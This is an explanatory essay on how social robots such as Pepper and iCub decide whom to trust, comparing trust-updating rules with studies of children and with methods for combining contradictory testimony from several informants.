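The robot Pepper follows anyone it knows who has been right more often than wrong. If a person has given it fifty honest answers, fifty lies only make her record even, and Pepper starts to distrust her after the fifty-first.

The importance scores don't help here, because the robot uses them only to build networks for strangers. Vinanzi and colleagues illustrate the scores' purpose with an informant who has always been truthful and suddenly tricks the robot. As they describe the algorithm, her lie can go into the pool for strangers three times but counts only once in her own network. The lie would therefore make the robot noticeably warier of people it has never met, but hardly warier of her.

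One remedy is to let old evidence count for less. Suppose that before adding each new round, the robot multiplies all its earlier counts for that person by 0.8. However long a good record gets, it can then never be worth more than five honest answers, since 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on adds up to 5. If the person begins to lie, the counts change quickly:

| Lies after fifty honest answers | Plain count (honest, lies) | Count with forgetting (honest, lies) |
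|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 0 | 5.00, 0 |
| 1 | 50, 1 | 4.00, 1.00 |
| 2 | 50, 2 | 3.20, 1.80 |
| 3 | 50, 3 | 2.56, 2.44 |
| 4 | 50, 4 | 2.05, 2.95 |

Four lies are now enough to overturn the record, instead of fifty-one. But the rule treats lies and mistakes the same way, so it penalizes honest people's mistakes just as heavily. If someone is right three times in four and errs at random, her errors will outweigh her right answers in about 6 per cent of rounds. In those rounds the robot will do the opposite of what she says and usually be wrong. With a plain count, this would almost never happen after the first fifty rounds.

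Real mistakes also tend to come in clusters. A nurse who reads from last week's medication chart might give a care robot four wrong answers in one morning and lose a reputation for accuracy built over months, even though all four errors had the same cause.

Slower forgetting weakens both effects. If the robot multiplies by 0.95 instead of 0.8, it doesn't detect a liar who has first given fifty honest answers until her thirteenth lie, but it misjudges the person who is right three times in four in fewer than one round in a thousand. Which rate is better depends on how often people change and how much harm a lie does, and the sticker game gives no information about either.

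Forgetting also makes the robot quick to restore trust. After the four lies in the table, a single honest answer brings the counts to 2.64 and 2.36, and the robot trusts her again. This is useful if she had made an honest mistake and has now corrected it, but it also helps a liar.

### The informant who earns trust in order to abuse it

So far the liar has simply changed her behaviour, but a more calculating one would tell the truth at first so that the robot believes her later. Online marketplaces have the same problem with sellers who collect good ratings on cheap items and then take the money for an expensive one without sending it. In a home, someone could tell the robot the truth about mealtimes and visitors for weeks, then lie once about whether a patient has had her tablets.

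A rule that relies on a person's record can't stop her first lie, because until then her record is the same as an honest person's. It can only limit how much she gains by lying. Reputation systems, which are programs that turn past ratings into a score, can do this in several ways, such as forgetting old ratings so that a long good record doesn't keep her score high through many lies.

Another option is to make trust fall faster than it rises. If the robot counted every wrong answer as heavily as ten right ones, fifty honest answers would offset only five lies. But an informant would then have to be right more than ten times in eleven, or about 91 per cent of the time, to be trusted at all, and many well-meaning people are less accurate than that.

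A robot can also weight each answer by what was at stake. Fifty correct answers about mealtimes would then add little support to a claim about medicine. This rule handles a person who is honest about small things and dishonest about large ones better than either of the other rules does, without penalizing honest people for minor slips. But the robot has to know the stakes, whereas Pepper's network counts every round the same. The rule also gives the robot little reason to trust anyone about rare and important events, so it may have to check those for itself or ask somebody else.

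Marketplaces also face sellers who abandon a bad reputation and return under a new name. Charging for entry or giving newcomers little trust discourages this. Pepper recognises people by their faces, so one person can't easily start again. But it still trusts strangers generously after good experiences with other people, so a tricker who needs to deceive it only once doesn't have to build a record.

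An informant who understands the robot's rule can do more damage than one who always lies. She can lie whenever the robot is about to believe her and tell the truth whenever it is about to do the opposite of what she says. If the robot's choices are predictable, she can make it wrong every time, while a robot that ignored her and guessed would be right half the time. This is true whether the robot simply counts her past answers or gradually forgets them, however fast it forgets. Doing the opposite of what a person says is therefore safe only if she keeps lying regardless of how the robot responds, like the instructed trickers in the experiment. If she adapts, ignoring her advice is safer than reversing it.

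### How quickly children change their minds

Most experiments on selective trust show children two speakers whose accuracy doesn't change, but a few have followed children's trust in one person from round to round. In *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant's ongoing accuracy*, Ronfard and Lane (2016) had 120 children aged four to seven play four rounds of a sticker game. In each round, a woman on video looked into two cups and said which one held the sticker. She was wrong once, in the first, second or third round.

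The second column below gives the proportion of children who followed her, calculated from the published odds. The other two columns come from a tally that starts at the children's initial level of trust and adds each right or wrong answer. In one version that initial trust counts as much as one round, and in the other it counts as much as ten, as it does for Pepper.

| Her record so far | Children who followed her | First impression worth one round | First impression worth ten rounds |
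|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Wrong once | 26% | 34% | 62% |
| Right once | 79% | 84% | 71% |
| Right once, wrong once | 49% | 56% | 65% |
| Right twice | 90% | 89% | 73% |
| Right twice, wrong once | 74% | 67% | 68% |

The tally with the weak first impression stays within about eight percentage points of the children throughout. It is similar to Shafto and colleagues' model of four-year-olds, in which the prior has the strength of a single past encounter. Children of this age seem to trust a stranger somewhat at first and stop after one bad answer, whereas Pepper, with its ten borrowed episodes, would keep trusting the stranger for much longer. A good fit to six percentages doesn't prove that children keep a tally, but it suggests that ten episodes are too many for a robot meant to imitate them.

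Ronfard and Lane expected the timing of the error to matter as well. By the last round, all the children had seen the woman be right twice and wrong once. She was followed by 67 per cent of those who had seen her make the mistake in the first round, 69 per cent of those who had seen it in the second, and 86 per cent of those who had seen it in the third. Under a rule that discounts older evidence, the pattern would be reversed, with trust lowest straight after a mistake. The differences are not statistically reliable on their own, so the safest reading is that children weighed the whole record, with no sign of forgetting over three rounds.

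Half of the children heard the woman apologise and say she had made a mistake. They were more likely than the others to believe that she hadn't misled them on purpose, but no more likely to follow her next time. An apology doesn't explain what went wrong, and Ronfard and Lane suggest that giving a reason, such as that she couldn't see the sticker, might work better.

Adults were slower than children to stop following a person who was wrong every time. In *Children's and adults' epistemic trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants* (Ronfard and Lane, 2019), 66 children aged four to seven and 62 adults watched a woman give six wrong answers in a row. After her first error, most of the children already chose the cup she hadn't picked. Adults followed her about half the time after one or two errors, and mostly went against her answers only after the third. Ronfard and Lane had not predicted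 this difference. They suggested afterward that adults have more experience of people and so don't expect anyone to be wrong over and over.

Nearly all the adults decided that she was misleading them on purpose, and came to see her as less nice but cleverer than at first. About half of the children still thought she had made mistakes, and on average they continued to rate her as a little nice and a little smart. The adults' judgments resemble the model by Shafto and colleagues, which treats repeated errors by someone who has looked as evidence that she is unhelpful, not that she lacks knowledge. Many of the children seem to have learned that her answers were wrong without deciding that she was a deceiver, much as Pepper's network does. Ronfard and Lane suspect that such children would quickly trust her again if she became accurate, and that adults would distrust her for longer because of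 how they had judged her character, but they did not test this.

Long acquaintance affects how children respond to a person's mistakes. In an experiment by Corriveau and Harris with a familiar and an unfamiliar teacher, five-year-olds accepted 79 per cent of the familiar teacher's answers before she made four naming mistakes and 15 per cent afterwards. The share fell from 68 to 52 per cent among four-year-olds and from 66 to 57 per cent among three-year-olds, but neither group's overall preference changed reliably.

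Corriveau and Harris also asked the children twice which teacher had been better at answering and whether each had been good at it. Straight after the mistakes, three-year-olds whose own teacher had been wrong answered correctly 67 per cent of the time. After four more naming questions, this fell to 27 per cent. Four-year-olds fell from 75 to 54 per cent, while five-year-olds hardly changed. Corriveau and Harris think the younger children misremembered what didn't fit their idea of the teacher. If so, they forgot a trusted person's surprising behaviour first, which is the opposite of what Pepper's designers assumed about betrayals.

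This seems to be because what preschoolers remember about informants depends on whether it agrees with what they already believed. They don't quickly forget everything about informants. *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) found that their preference for an accurate speaker can last a week.

Children can also learn about a stranger from what others say about her, which Pepper's memory doesn't include. In *Updating trust* (2024), 201 children aged four to eight heard that an informant was either honest or dishonest. She then gave five wrong answers followed by six right ones. What the children had heard strongly affected their trust in the earliest rounds, when they had little experience of her. In a second study with 144 children, her right and wrong answers came in a less predictable order, and only children of about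 seven and older relied on her reputation when experience gave no clear guide to what she would do next.

The first of those games is a useful test for robots too. With a plain count, Pepper would do the opposite of what the informant said for her first five right answers and be undecided before the sixth. With old counts multiplied by 0.8, it would trust her after three right answers. Forgetting helps an informant who has sincerely reformed as much as it hurts one who has just started lying.

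In the longer run, children seem to learn more like a tally, in which each new event matters less than the one before. *Trusting wisely?*, a preprint, describes a game in which 96 children aged six to eleven decided over 40 trials how much to share with a trustworthy partner and an untrustworthy one. In the model that fitted them best, each child began with an expectation of trust and adjusted it by smaller amounts over time. This is sensible when partners don't change, because it keeps the child's impression from swinging with every trial. But the same children would be slow to notice if the trustworthy partner began to cheat in the thirtieth trial.

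## How can a robot learn from a teacher when nobody says who was right?

At the end of each round of the sticker game, the learner sees where the sticker was and can mark the informant right or wrong. A robot learning new words can't check its informant this way. If somebody holds up a strange object and calls it a mido, the robot can't tell by looking at the object whether that is its name. Children face the same problem in the naming experiments.

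*A Developmental Cognitive Architecture for Trust and Theory of Mind* (Patacchiola and Cangelosi, 2022) describes Thrive, a system for this situation built into the humanoid robot iCub. The paper reports that Thrive replicated two experiments with children and that its results were in line with the children's. Patacchiola had tested an earlier version for his thesis by having the iCub repeat the experiment in which Koenig and Harris presented children with an accurate and an inaccurate speaker. The thesis describes that version in enough detail to work through by hand.

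### Replacing the reward

The system uses actor-critic learning, a form of trial and error with two parts. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic predicts how well it will turn out. After each attempt, the system compares the outcome with the prediction. If the outcome was better, the system makes the actor more likely to repeat that choice and raises the critic's prediction. A robot could learn to throw a ball into a bucket this way, because every throw ends in a hit or a miss.

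When a robot learns a new word, it gets no feedback on whether it is right. Patacchiola therefore replaces the reward with a penalty that the robot calculates from what it knows about the speaker. He assumes that holding a belief that a reliable person contradicts carries a penalty, so the robot learns by reducing this penalty.

The robot stores what it learns in self-organising maps, which are sets of units tuned to different inputs. The unit that best matches an input is called the winner, and training adjusts the units until similar inputs activate the same unit or its neighbours. One map receives a small patch of the camera image and another receives words. The program connects a sight with a word by strengthening or weakening the links between the winning units.

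In the experiment, the visual map responded to colour. The ball was blue, the cup green and the dog yellow, so the robot would presumably have called a blue cup a ball. This makes the robot a poor model of how children learn what words mean, but the limitation matters less for the question of whom to believe.

### From a label to a belief

When a speaker shows the robot an object and says "That's a mido", the program goes through five steps:

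1. The robot forms a belief, which is either to accept or to reject "mido" as the object's name. It draws this belief at random according to the current strength of each option, so with a new object it is as likely to accept as to reject.
2. It works out how confident it is.
3. If it is confident, it updates the speaker's reputation, counting her as right if she agrees with its belief and wrong if she doesn't. If it is unsure, it leaves her reputation alone.
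4. A Bayesian network combines her reputation, the robot's confidence and whether the two agree, and returns a cost.
5. The cost strengthens or weakens the belief.

Confidence depends on the entropy of the belief, which is 1 when both options are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If the robot gives "accept" a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.47, so the robot treats itself as confident 53 per cent of the time. At 0.99, the figure is 92 per cent. (The formula in the thesis divides by the number of options instead of by the largest possible entropy. Taken literally, it would make a robot with no idea at all count as confident at least half the time, so it is probably a misprint.)

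A speaker's reputation is the number of times she agreed with the robot when it was confident, divided by the number of times it was confident and she spoke. The robot then looks up the cost:

| Robot's opinion of the speaker | Speaker and robot | Standard robot, confident | Standard robot, unsure | Robot standing for three-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Agree | Negative | Negative | Negative |
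| Reliable | Disagree | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Unreliable | Agree | Negative | Zero | Negative |
| Unreliable | Disagree | Negative | Zero | Positive |

A negative cost is supposed to strengthen the robot's belief and a positive one to weaken it. But the equations in the thesis add the cost to the belief's strength, which would do the reverse, so the working program must change the sign somewhere.

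The robot usually has a mixed opinion of a speaker, which the network represents with probabilities. In one of Patacchiola's examples, the speaker's reputation is 75 per cent and the robot has a 40 per cent chance of being confident. If they disagree, the cost has a 75 per cent chance of being positive. The other 25 per cent, when the speaker counts as unreliable, is split between a negative cost (10 per cent) and a cost of zero (15 per cent).

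In the mido example, suppose the speaker is reliable. If the robot happens to accept the name, it agrees with her, and the negative cost strengthens its acceptance. If it happens to reject the name, the positive cost weakens its rejection. Either way, it moves towards calling the object a mido. With an unreliable speaker, the cost is zero and the robot learns nothing. This is sensible for names, because a wrong name has no opposite for the robot to choose instead.

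This design also handles partly reliable people better than Pepper's network. If someone is right three times in four about things the robot knows, her reputation settles at 75 per cent, while Pepper's probability of following her falls towards one half the longer they talk. Pasquini and colleagues had compared speakers of 75 and 25 per cent accuracy in 2007, so Patacchiola could have tried the same comparison on the robot, although he thought too little research existed to say how children treat inconsistent informants.

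### Repeating the naming experiment

The iCub began without any words. An experimenter acting as a caregiver taught it the names of six objects that Koenig and Harris had used: a ball, a cup, a book, a shoe, a dog and a chair. Patacchiola set the caregiver's reputation to 99 per cent in advance. The accurate and the inaccurate speaker then named some of these objects, and the caregiver asked the robot which speaker had not been good at answering. The two speakers then disagreed about the names of new objects, and the caregiver asked the robot what each object was called.

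Patacchiola ran the experiment 25 times with the standard cost table and 25 times with the altered one, starting from different random settings each time.

| Group | Identified the inaccurate speaker | Accurate speaker's names chosen, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 83% | 2.11 |
| Standard robot | 76% | 2.0 |
| Three-year-olds | 74% | 1.19 |
| Robot standing for three-year-olds | 76% | 1.4 |
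| Guessing between the two speakers | 50% | 1.5 |

The thesis gives the chance score for names as 2, which would make the robot's score of 2.0 no better than guessing. However, the children's published test statistics fit a chance score of 1.5.

The altered robot can say who was inaccurate but doesn't use this when it learns a name. Three-year-olds in the original experiment did the same. Pepper's network can't reproduce this behavior. The iCub can, because it answers the caregiver's question from the stored reputations alone, while the name it learns also depends on the cost table.

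Patacchiola concludes that an immature theory of mind affects how children use a speaker's reputation but doesn't directly affect their memory of it. The altered table has that conclusion built in. It doesn't distinguish reliable from unreliable speakers, and nothing in it represents what a speaker believes or intends. It could equally represent a general bias towards believing people, or trouble holding back a first response. The robot's score is therefore not evidence for theory of mind over those explanations.

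Researchers could test one prediction that follows from the altered table. If an unreliable speaker disagrees with something the robot is confident about, the cost is positive, so the robot's correct belief weakens. Each time the unreliable speaker calls the ball a shoe, the robot should come a little closer to accepting "shoe". Three-year-olds who have just listened to such a speaker should then be less sure what a ball is called. This seems unlikely, given that even 16-month-olds supply the right word when an adult misnames a familiar object.

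The comparison also depends on which experiment with children one chooses. The standard robot's score of two names out of three, or 67 per cent, is close to that of the four-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's experiment. But it equals that of the three-year-olds in the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, where four-year-olds reached 88 per cent. By the second experiment's figures, the standard robot looks like a three-year-old, and the altered robot, at 47 per cent, resembles neither age group.

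### What 25 runs of one program can show

Patacchiola tested whether the robot's scores differed from chance, as Koenig and Harris had done with the children's scores. The standard robot chose the accurate speaker's names significantly more often than chance, but the altered robot did not.

With children, such a test helps to show whether a result would hold for other children like them. But a second run of the robot is just the same program with different random numbers. The test can show that the program's average score is above 1.5 and help rule out a lucky run, but it doesn't show whether children work the same way.

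The altered robot's failure to differ from chance means even less, because it depends on how many runs Patacchiola did. With the same average of 1.4 and the same spread, about 370 runs would have made the difference from 1.5 statistically significant, without making the robot any less similar to the children. A better way to support the claim of similarity would be to decide beforehand how close the robot's average has to be to the children's, then check whether the data rule out a larger gap.

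Individual scores varied more among four-year-olds (standard deviation 1.08) than among runs of the standard robot (0.75). If every answer were a separate draw with a two in three chance of being right, the standard deviation would be 0.82. So the robot's runs look like separate draws with the same odds, whereas the children seem to have differed from one another, some following the accurate speaker almost every time and others hardly ever. Patacchiola meant the random starting settings to stand in for differences between children, but they don't seem to have produced lasting differences between robots.

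The robot also relies on chance when it answers who was inaccurate. It draws "reliable" or "unreliable" for each speaker with a probability set by his reputation, and guesses if both draws are the same. Its probability of naming the right person is therefore one half plus half the difference between the two reputations. Suppose it has judged each speaker confidently on three objects, starting from one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. The reputations are then 0.8 and 0.2, and it will be right 80 per cent of the time. If it always named the speaker with the lower reputation, it would be right every time. Its results are close to the children's 83 and 74 per cent in large part because it was designed to draw its answers at random.

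The thesis also claims support for the hypothesis that brain areas involved in trust belong to an actor-critic system and adjust the signal reaching the critic. Scores on a naming task are weak evidence for this, since many systems without a critic could produce them. The critic also has no effect on any answer in this experiment. There is no outside reward and no later step to look ahead to, so the equations reduce the learning signal to the cost alone. The program updates the critic's predictions but never uses them to adjust the actor.

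### If the first teacher was wrong

The robot judges speakers by whether they agree with the beliefs it got from the caregiver. Agreement is a good measure of accuracy as long as the caregiver was right, but the robot penalises speakers who are right about something the caregiver got wrong.

Suppose the caregiver mixed up two words, calling the ball a cup and the cup a ball, but named the dog correctly. The robot is now confident about all three. Three new people each name the same objects:

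| New speaker | Actual accuracy | Reputation with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Names everything correctly | 100% | 33% |
| Makes the same mix-up as the caregiver | 33% | 100% |
| Gets everything wrong in some other way | 0% | 0% |

The robot has ranked the first two people in the wrong order. When it meets a new object, it will learn about three times as fast from the person who shares the caregiver's mistake as from the accurate one, so a mistake about two words affects whom the robot believes about every other word.

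The accurate speaker can't easily correct this mistake. If she holds up the cup again and says "cup", the robot confidently rejects the name. The cost is positive if the robot counts her as reliable and negative if it doesn't. If her reputation is about a third or lower, her correction is at least twice as likely to strengthen the mistake as to weaken it. A stranger whose first remark is a correction does even worse, because the program updates her reputation before it calculates the cost. If reputation is simply the share of her remarks judged correct, hers is already zero, because her only remark was judged wrong.

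She would do better to start with words the caregiver got right. After agreeing with the robot about ten objects, she could say "cup" and still have a reputation of 10/11, or 91 per cent, so the cost would probably be positive and the mistaken belief would weaken. A speaker tends to change a confident robot's belief only if she has agreed with the robot more than half the time.

The trouble comes more from the caregiver being the first teacher than from his 99 per cent reputation. A robot that knows no words is unsure, and no entry in the standard table pushes an unsure robot away from what a speaker says. If the caregiver had started at 50 per cent like everybody else, the cost would be zero about half the time and would push the robot towards his words the other half. The robot would learn more slowly but end up with the same vocabulary.

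His reputation would then rise each time he said "ball" again. Once the robot is confident that the object is a ball, it counts his answer as right, although he is only repeating what he taught it. As the algorithm is written, any speaker who gets the robot to accept a new word, such as "mido", can improve their reputation by repeating it.

To prevent this, the robot would have to record who taught it each word and judge each person only on words it had learned from someone else. The thesis version records how reliable each speaker has been, but not who taught it each word. This change would stop a person's own teaching from counting as evidence of their reliability, but it would not correct the caregiver's original error.

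Feedback from outside could correct the robot. If it asked for the ball and someone handed it the cup, it would have a reason to doubt the word, regardless of anyone's reputation. Patacchiola's general equations include a term for outside rewards alongside the internal cost, but he set the reward term to zero in this experiment. Children get such feedback all the time when they ask for things, which is probably one reason a parent's occasional mistake doesn't last.

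Patacchiola defends the high starting reputation by arguing that infants treat caregivers as reliable. That assumption is reasonable for most children, and any learner has to begin by trusting something it hasn't checked. A robot's first teacher is less certain to deserve that trust. Lange, Kirtay and Hafner (2023), in *From Human to Robot Interactions*, suggest that judging trustworthiness accurately could help prevent failures like that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. The iCub's rule would protect such a system only if decent people had taught it first. If Tay's users had been its first teachers, it would have adopted their language and then lowered the reputation of anyone who objected.

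### Trusting whoever saves effort

Only five of the 101 papers that Vinanzi and colleagues reviewed have a humanoid robot doing the trusting. Besides Thrive and Pepper's sticker game, the five include work by Murat Kirtay, Verena Hafner, Minoru Asada and Erhan Oztop, who avoid the question of who is right. In their model, a robot should trust partners who reduce how much computing it has to do. They compare this computing to the mental effort people spend on a task, which, according to Lange and colleagues, affects how far people trust a human or robot partner.

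In *Trust me! I am a robot*, the robot Pepper performs a series of visual recall tasks using an auto-associative memory, a network that stores patterns and responds to an input by settling step by step on a stored pattern that resembles it. A second module turns the amount of computing each recall takes into an internal reward, which is higher when the recall takes less computing. Pepper learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It works with a reliable instructor, a less reliable one and one who gives random guidance, and compares the average total reward it collects with each.

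No one has to tell the robot which instructor gave good advice. *Modeling robot trust based on emergent emotion in an interactive task* uses the same three kinds of instructor and reports that the robot could tell them apart. When free to choose, it trusted the reliable one, which increased its total reward and reduced the computing needed for the next task.

Later experiments extended the model to other partners. In *Forming robot trust in heterogeneous agents* (2022), the small robot Nao had to recall patterns of sounds and images with help from either Pepper or a person. The helper's guidance was reliable, unreliable or random. *Trust in robot-robot scaffolding* (2023) had Pepper teach a less capable "infant" Nao. To see how much theory of mind and a memory of past tasks improved Pepper's teaching, the researchers gave it these abilities in only some conditions. Overall, they found that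 trust based on computing effort led to effective partner choices and teaching.

In the experiments where the robot chose an instructor, the reliable instructor also saved it effort. The results therefore show that a robot can find the partner who makes its task easiest, but not that this partner tells the truth. To separate truthfulness from ease, the researchers would need a correct instructor who is more demanding than a wrong one.

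In a home, how much effort a person saves a robot is often a poor guide to whether that person is telling the truth. A visitor who tells a care robot that the patient has already had her tablets saves it a trip to the medicine cupboard, while a nurse who asks it to check the chart gives it more to do. A robot that based trust only on effort saved would trust the visitor more, even if he was lying.

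The measure may also depend, as the iCub does, on what the robot learned first. An auto-associative memory generally recalls a pattern more easily if it closely resembles something already stored, so a partner who keeps to familiar material would seem more trustworthy than one who introduces something new, even if the new material is correct and the robot needs it. Counting the effort saved over weeks instead of over a single task might raise a good teacher's rating, since what she teaches could make later tasks easier.

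By Lange and colleagues' definition, a robot trusts a partner when the partner's actions turn out to benefit the robot. Saving effort is a more natural measure under this definition, because the robot's goal may simply be to reduce its own load. This works well for a shared task in which both partners want the same result and the robot can measure its progress. Believing testimony is different, because a false statement can make the robot's work easier while harming the person it is supposed to look after.

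In *Advancing Humanoid Robots for Social Integration*, some of the same researchers (Taliaronak, Lange and colleagues) note that the effort-based model also ignores social signs of trustworthiness, such as gestures. Lange and colleagues describe a version that combines gestures with effort. Gestures give the robot some evidence about a partner that doesn't depend on how hard the task was, though a practised deceiver can control them too.

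In 2023, Lange and colleagues knew of no psychological research on how people would judge a robot that used any of these systems. They propose testing this, then using pairs of robots to study how trust changes over long periods, which is hard to do with people under controlled conditions. Testing people's judgments would be especially useful for the effort-based model, since people may not want to rely on a robot that favors whoever gives it the least work.

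## What should a robot believe when people contradict each other?

A care robot might hear from a nurse that a patient has not had her tablets, and from the patient's two sons that she has. Neither Pepper nor the iCub was built to weigh three statements together. Vinanzi and colleagues say that a single network could combine several informants, but Pepper played with one person at a time. The iCub heard two speakers disagree, but it adjusted its belief after each statement separately.

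### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the nurse is right 80 per cent of the time on such questions and each son 60 per cent. Suppose also that the robot has no view of its own and that each person's mistakes are independent of the others'. The chance that the nurse is right and both sons are wrong is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.128. The chance that she is wrong and both sons are right is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.072. One of these must have happened, so the probability that the nurse is right is 0.128 ÷ 0.2, or 0.64. The robot should believe her, though with less confidence than if the sons had said nothing.

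With more people, it is easier to add than to multiply. Each informant gets a weight, the natural logarithm of her odds of being right:

weight = ln [p ÷ (1 − p)]

| How often the informant is right | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |

The robot adds up the weights on each side. The nurse has 1.39 and the two sons together have 0.81. The difference of 0.58 corresponds to odds of about 1.78 to 1, or a probability of 0.64 again. A third son who agreed with his brothers would not change the robot's answer, but a fourth would. If the robot has its own reasons to expect one answer, it adds the log-odds of its prior as if they were another informant's weight.

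The robot can calculate these weights from the tally described earlier, as ln [(right + 1) ÷ (wrong + 1)]. This formula gives someone who has been right three times out of three the same weight as someone with 79 right answers and 19 wrong ones. Pepper's own probabilities would not work here because, for anyone who is only partly reliable, they drift towards one half, which corresponds to a weight of zero.

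A consistent tricker gets a negative weight. After six wrong answers out of six, his weight is ln (1 ÷ 7), or −1.95. If he and the nurse both say that a sticker is in the left box, the total for "left" is 1.39 − 1.95, or −0.56. The robot should therefore look in the right box, where it has a probability of about 0.64 of finding the sticker. A weight of zero is safer for a deceiver who adapts to the robot.

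The answer changes when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose there are ten cupboards, the nurse names one and both sons name another, with everybody's accuracy as before. If people who are wrong pick at random from the nine wrong cupboards, the probability that the tablets are in the nurse's cupboard is 0.16, and the probability that they are in the sons' is 0.81. Two people who make independent mistakes will rarely pick the same wrong cupboard, so their agreement is strong evidence. Even with three cupboards, the sons' choice is slightly more likely to be right than the nurse's.

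### Two people with one source

This assumes that the sons found out separately. If the younger son only repeats what his brother told him, the robot should treat them as one informant and count the weight of 0.41 once. The probability that the nurse is right about the tablets then rises from 0.64 to 0.73.

Counting copied testimony twice can also reverse the robot's decision. If each son were right 70 per cent of the time, two independent sons would outweigh the nurse by 1.69 to 1.39, but if one son merely copied the other, together they would have only 0.85. Even if the robot isn't sure whether the younger son copied his brother, it should side with the nurse if he does so in more than about one in five cases and otherwise judges for himself.

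Shared mistakes are the best clue to copying. Two accurate people will agree most of the time without speaking to each other, so agreement on right answers is weak evidence that one copied. But with ten cupboards to choose from, two people who are both wrong would name the same cupboard only one time in nine by chance. If they keep making the same mistakes, they probably have a common source. A robot that can talk could also ask each of them how they know.

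A single person who repeats herself raises the same problem. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed a Bayesian way for a learning agent to use inconsistent feedback from a person. It counts how often she has praised an action and subtracts how often she has criticised it. If the difference is Δ and her judgments are right with probability C, the probability that the action is good is:

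C<sup>Δ</sup> ÷ [C<sup>Δ</sup> + (1 − C)<sup>Δ</sup>]

This amounts to adding her log-odds Δ times. If she is right 80 per cent of the time and has praised an action five times without criticising it, the formula gives a 99.9 per cent probability that the action is right. That is correct if her errors are slips, since she is unlikely to press the wrong button five times running. If she has misunderstood the task, the later repetitions add nothing, and the figure should stay at 80 per cent.

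### Estimating reliability without the answers

So far the robot has known how reliable everybody is. When it can't check people's answers, it can still learn something from how often they agree with one another. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked this out for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody has the true one. Their method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the people:

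1. Guess the answer to every question, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each person's error rates as if those guesses were correct.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, as in the case of the nurse and the sons.
4. Estimate the error rates again, counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

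For example, suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal each answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Ann is right 90 per cent of the time, Ben 80 and Cal 60, and their errors are independent. The robot sees only how often all three agree and how often each person is the odd one out. On average, all three will agree on 44 questions, and Cal will be the odd one out on 30, Ben on 14 and Ann on 12.

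| Informant | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | After one revision | Where the estimate settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| Ben | 80% | 86% | 84% | 80% |
| Cal | 60% | 70% | 63% | 60% |

Judging Cal against the majority overstates his accuracy, because his own vote helps to form it. Ben and Cal together outweigh Ann if the robot uses the majority's figures, but she outweighs them under the settled figures, and she is right on 60 per cent of the 12 questions where she disagrees with both of them. A robot that took majority votes would be right on about 88 per cent of all the questions, which is worse than listening only to Ann.

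Dawid and Skene call their algorithm "slow but sure". It is slow here, as Ann's estimate is still below 87 per cent after four revisions, but it may not be sure. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, a 2026 paper about the same model, notes that a limited run of the algorithm may miss the best solution.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also states that the method needs at least three informative people whose errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. A shortcut for questions with two possible answers shows why. Let x be twice a person's accuracy minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. For any two people, twice their rate of agreement minus one equals the product of their x values. Ann agrees with Ben on 74 of 100 questions and with Cal on 58, while Ben and Cal agree on 56. The three products are 0.48,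 0.16 and 0.12, so Ann's x squared is 0.48 × 0.16 ÷ 0.12, or 0.64. Her x is therefore 0.8, which means her accuracy is 90 per cent. With only two people, there would be one product and two unknown x values, so neither could be worked out.

A hundred real questions would be far too few for this shortcut, because chance could easily move the agreement between Ben and Cal by five points. The shortcut would put Ann's accuracy at 80 per cent if they agreed on 61 questions instead of 56, and above 100 per cent if they agreed on 51. The method is better suited to projects in which many people label thousands of items than to a household of three people.

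How much Dawid and Skene's method improves on majority voting depends on the kind of mistakes people make. The method estimates each person's error rate separately for each true answer, so it can learn that a nurse's "yes" is more trustworthy than her "no". *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators labelling 1,500 items, two of whom gave mostly wrong answers. In one condition, the annotators missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1 per cent of the true labels, while majority voting and a rule that weighted each vote by reliability both recovered 79.4 per cent. Without the two bad annotators, and with errors that didn't depend on the true answer, the method's lead shrank to between 3 and 3.5 percentage points.

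### When most people are wrong together

The shortcut gives the wrong accuracies when one person copies another. Suppose Cal now repeats whatever Ben says. The two agree every time, and each agrees with Ann on 74 questions out of 100. The calculation then gives Ben and Cal an accuracy of 100 per cent and Ann 74 per cent. Ben is still wrong on one question in five, but only Ann ever disagrees with him, and the calculation counts each disagreement as her error.

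This can happen even when people don't copy each other. If the family all learned an old medication schedule and the new nurse has the current one, the robot will mistake their agreement for accuracy and her corrections for errors. If she contradicts them often enough, the robot may even give her a negative weight and treat what she says as evidence for the opposite.

More data of the same kind would never help, because two explanations fit the pattern of agreement equally well. Ann, Ben and Cal could be right 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time, or they could be right 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the time, with every true answer the reverse of what the robot thinks. The method chooses the first explanation only because it starts by assuming that people are mostly right.

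The remedy is to check some answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), which collected labels for what can be seen or heard in video clips, fixed the answers for a trusted subset of items and used those to set each annotator's starting error rates. A robot could do much the same by occasionally looking in the cupboard itself. *VGGSounder* also gave its in-house experts a strong head start, worth 50 imaginary answers, which is riskier for the same reason as the 99 per cent reputation that Patacchiola gave the iCub's caregiver.

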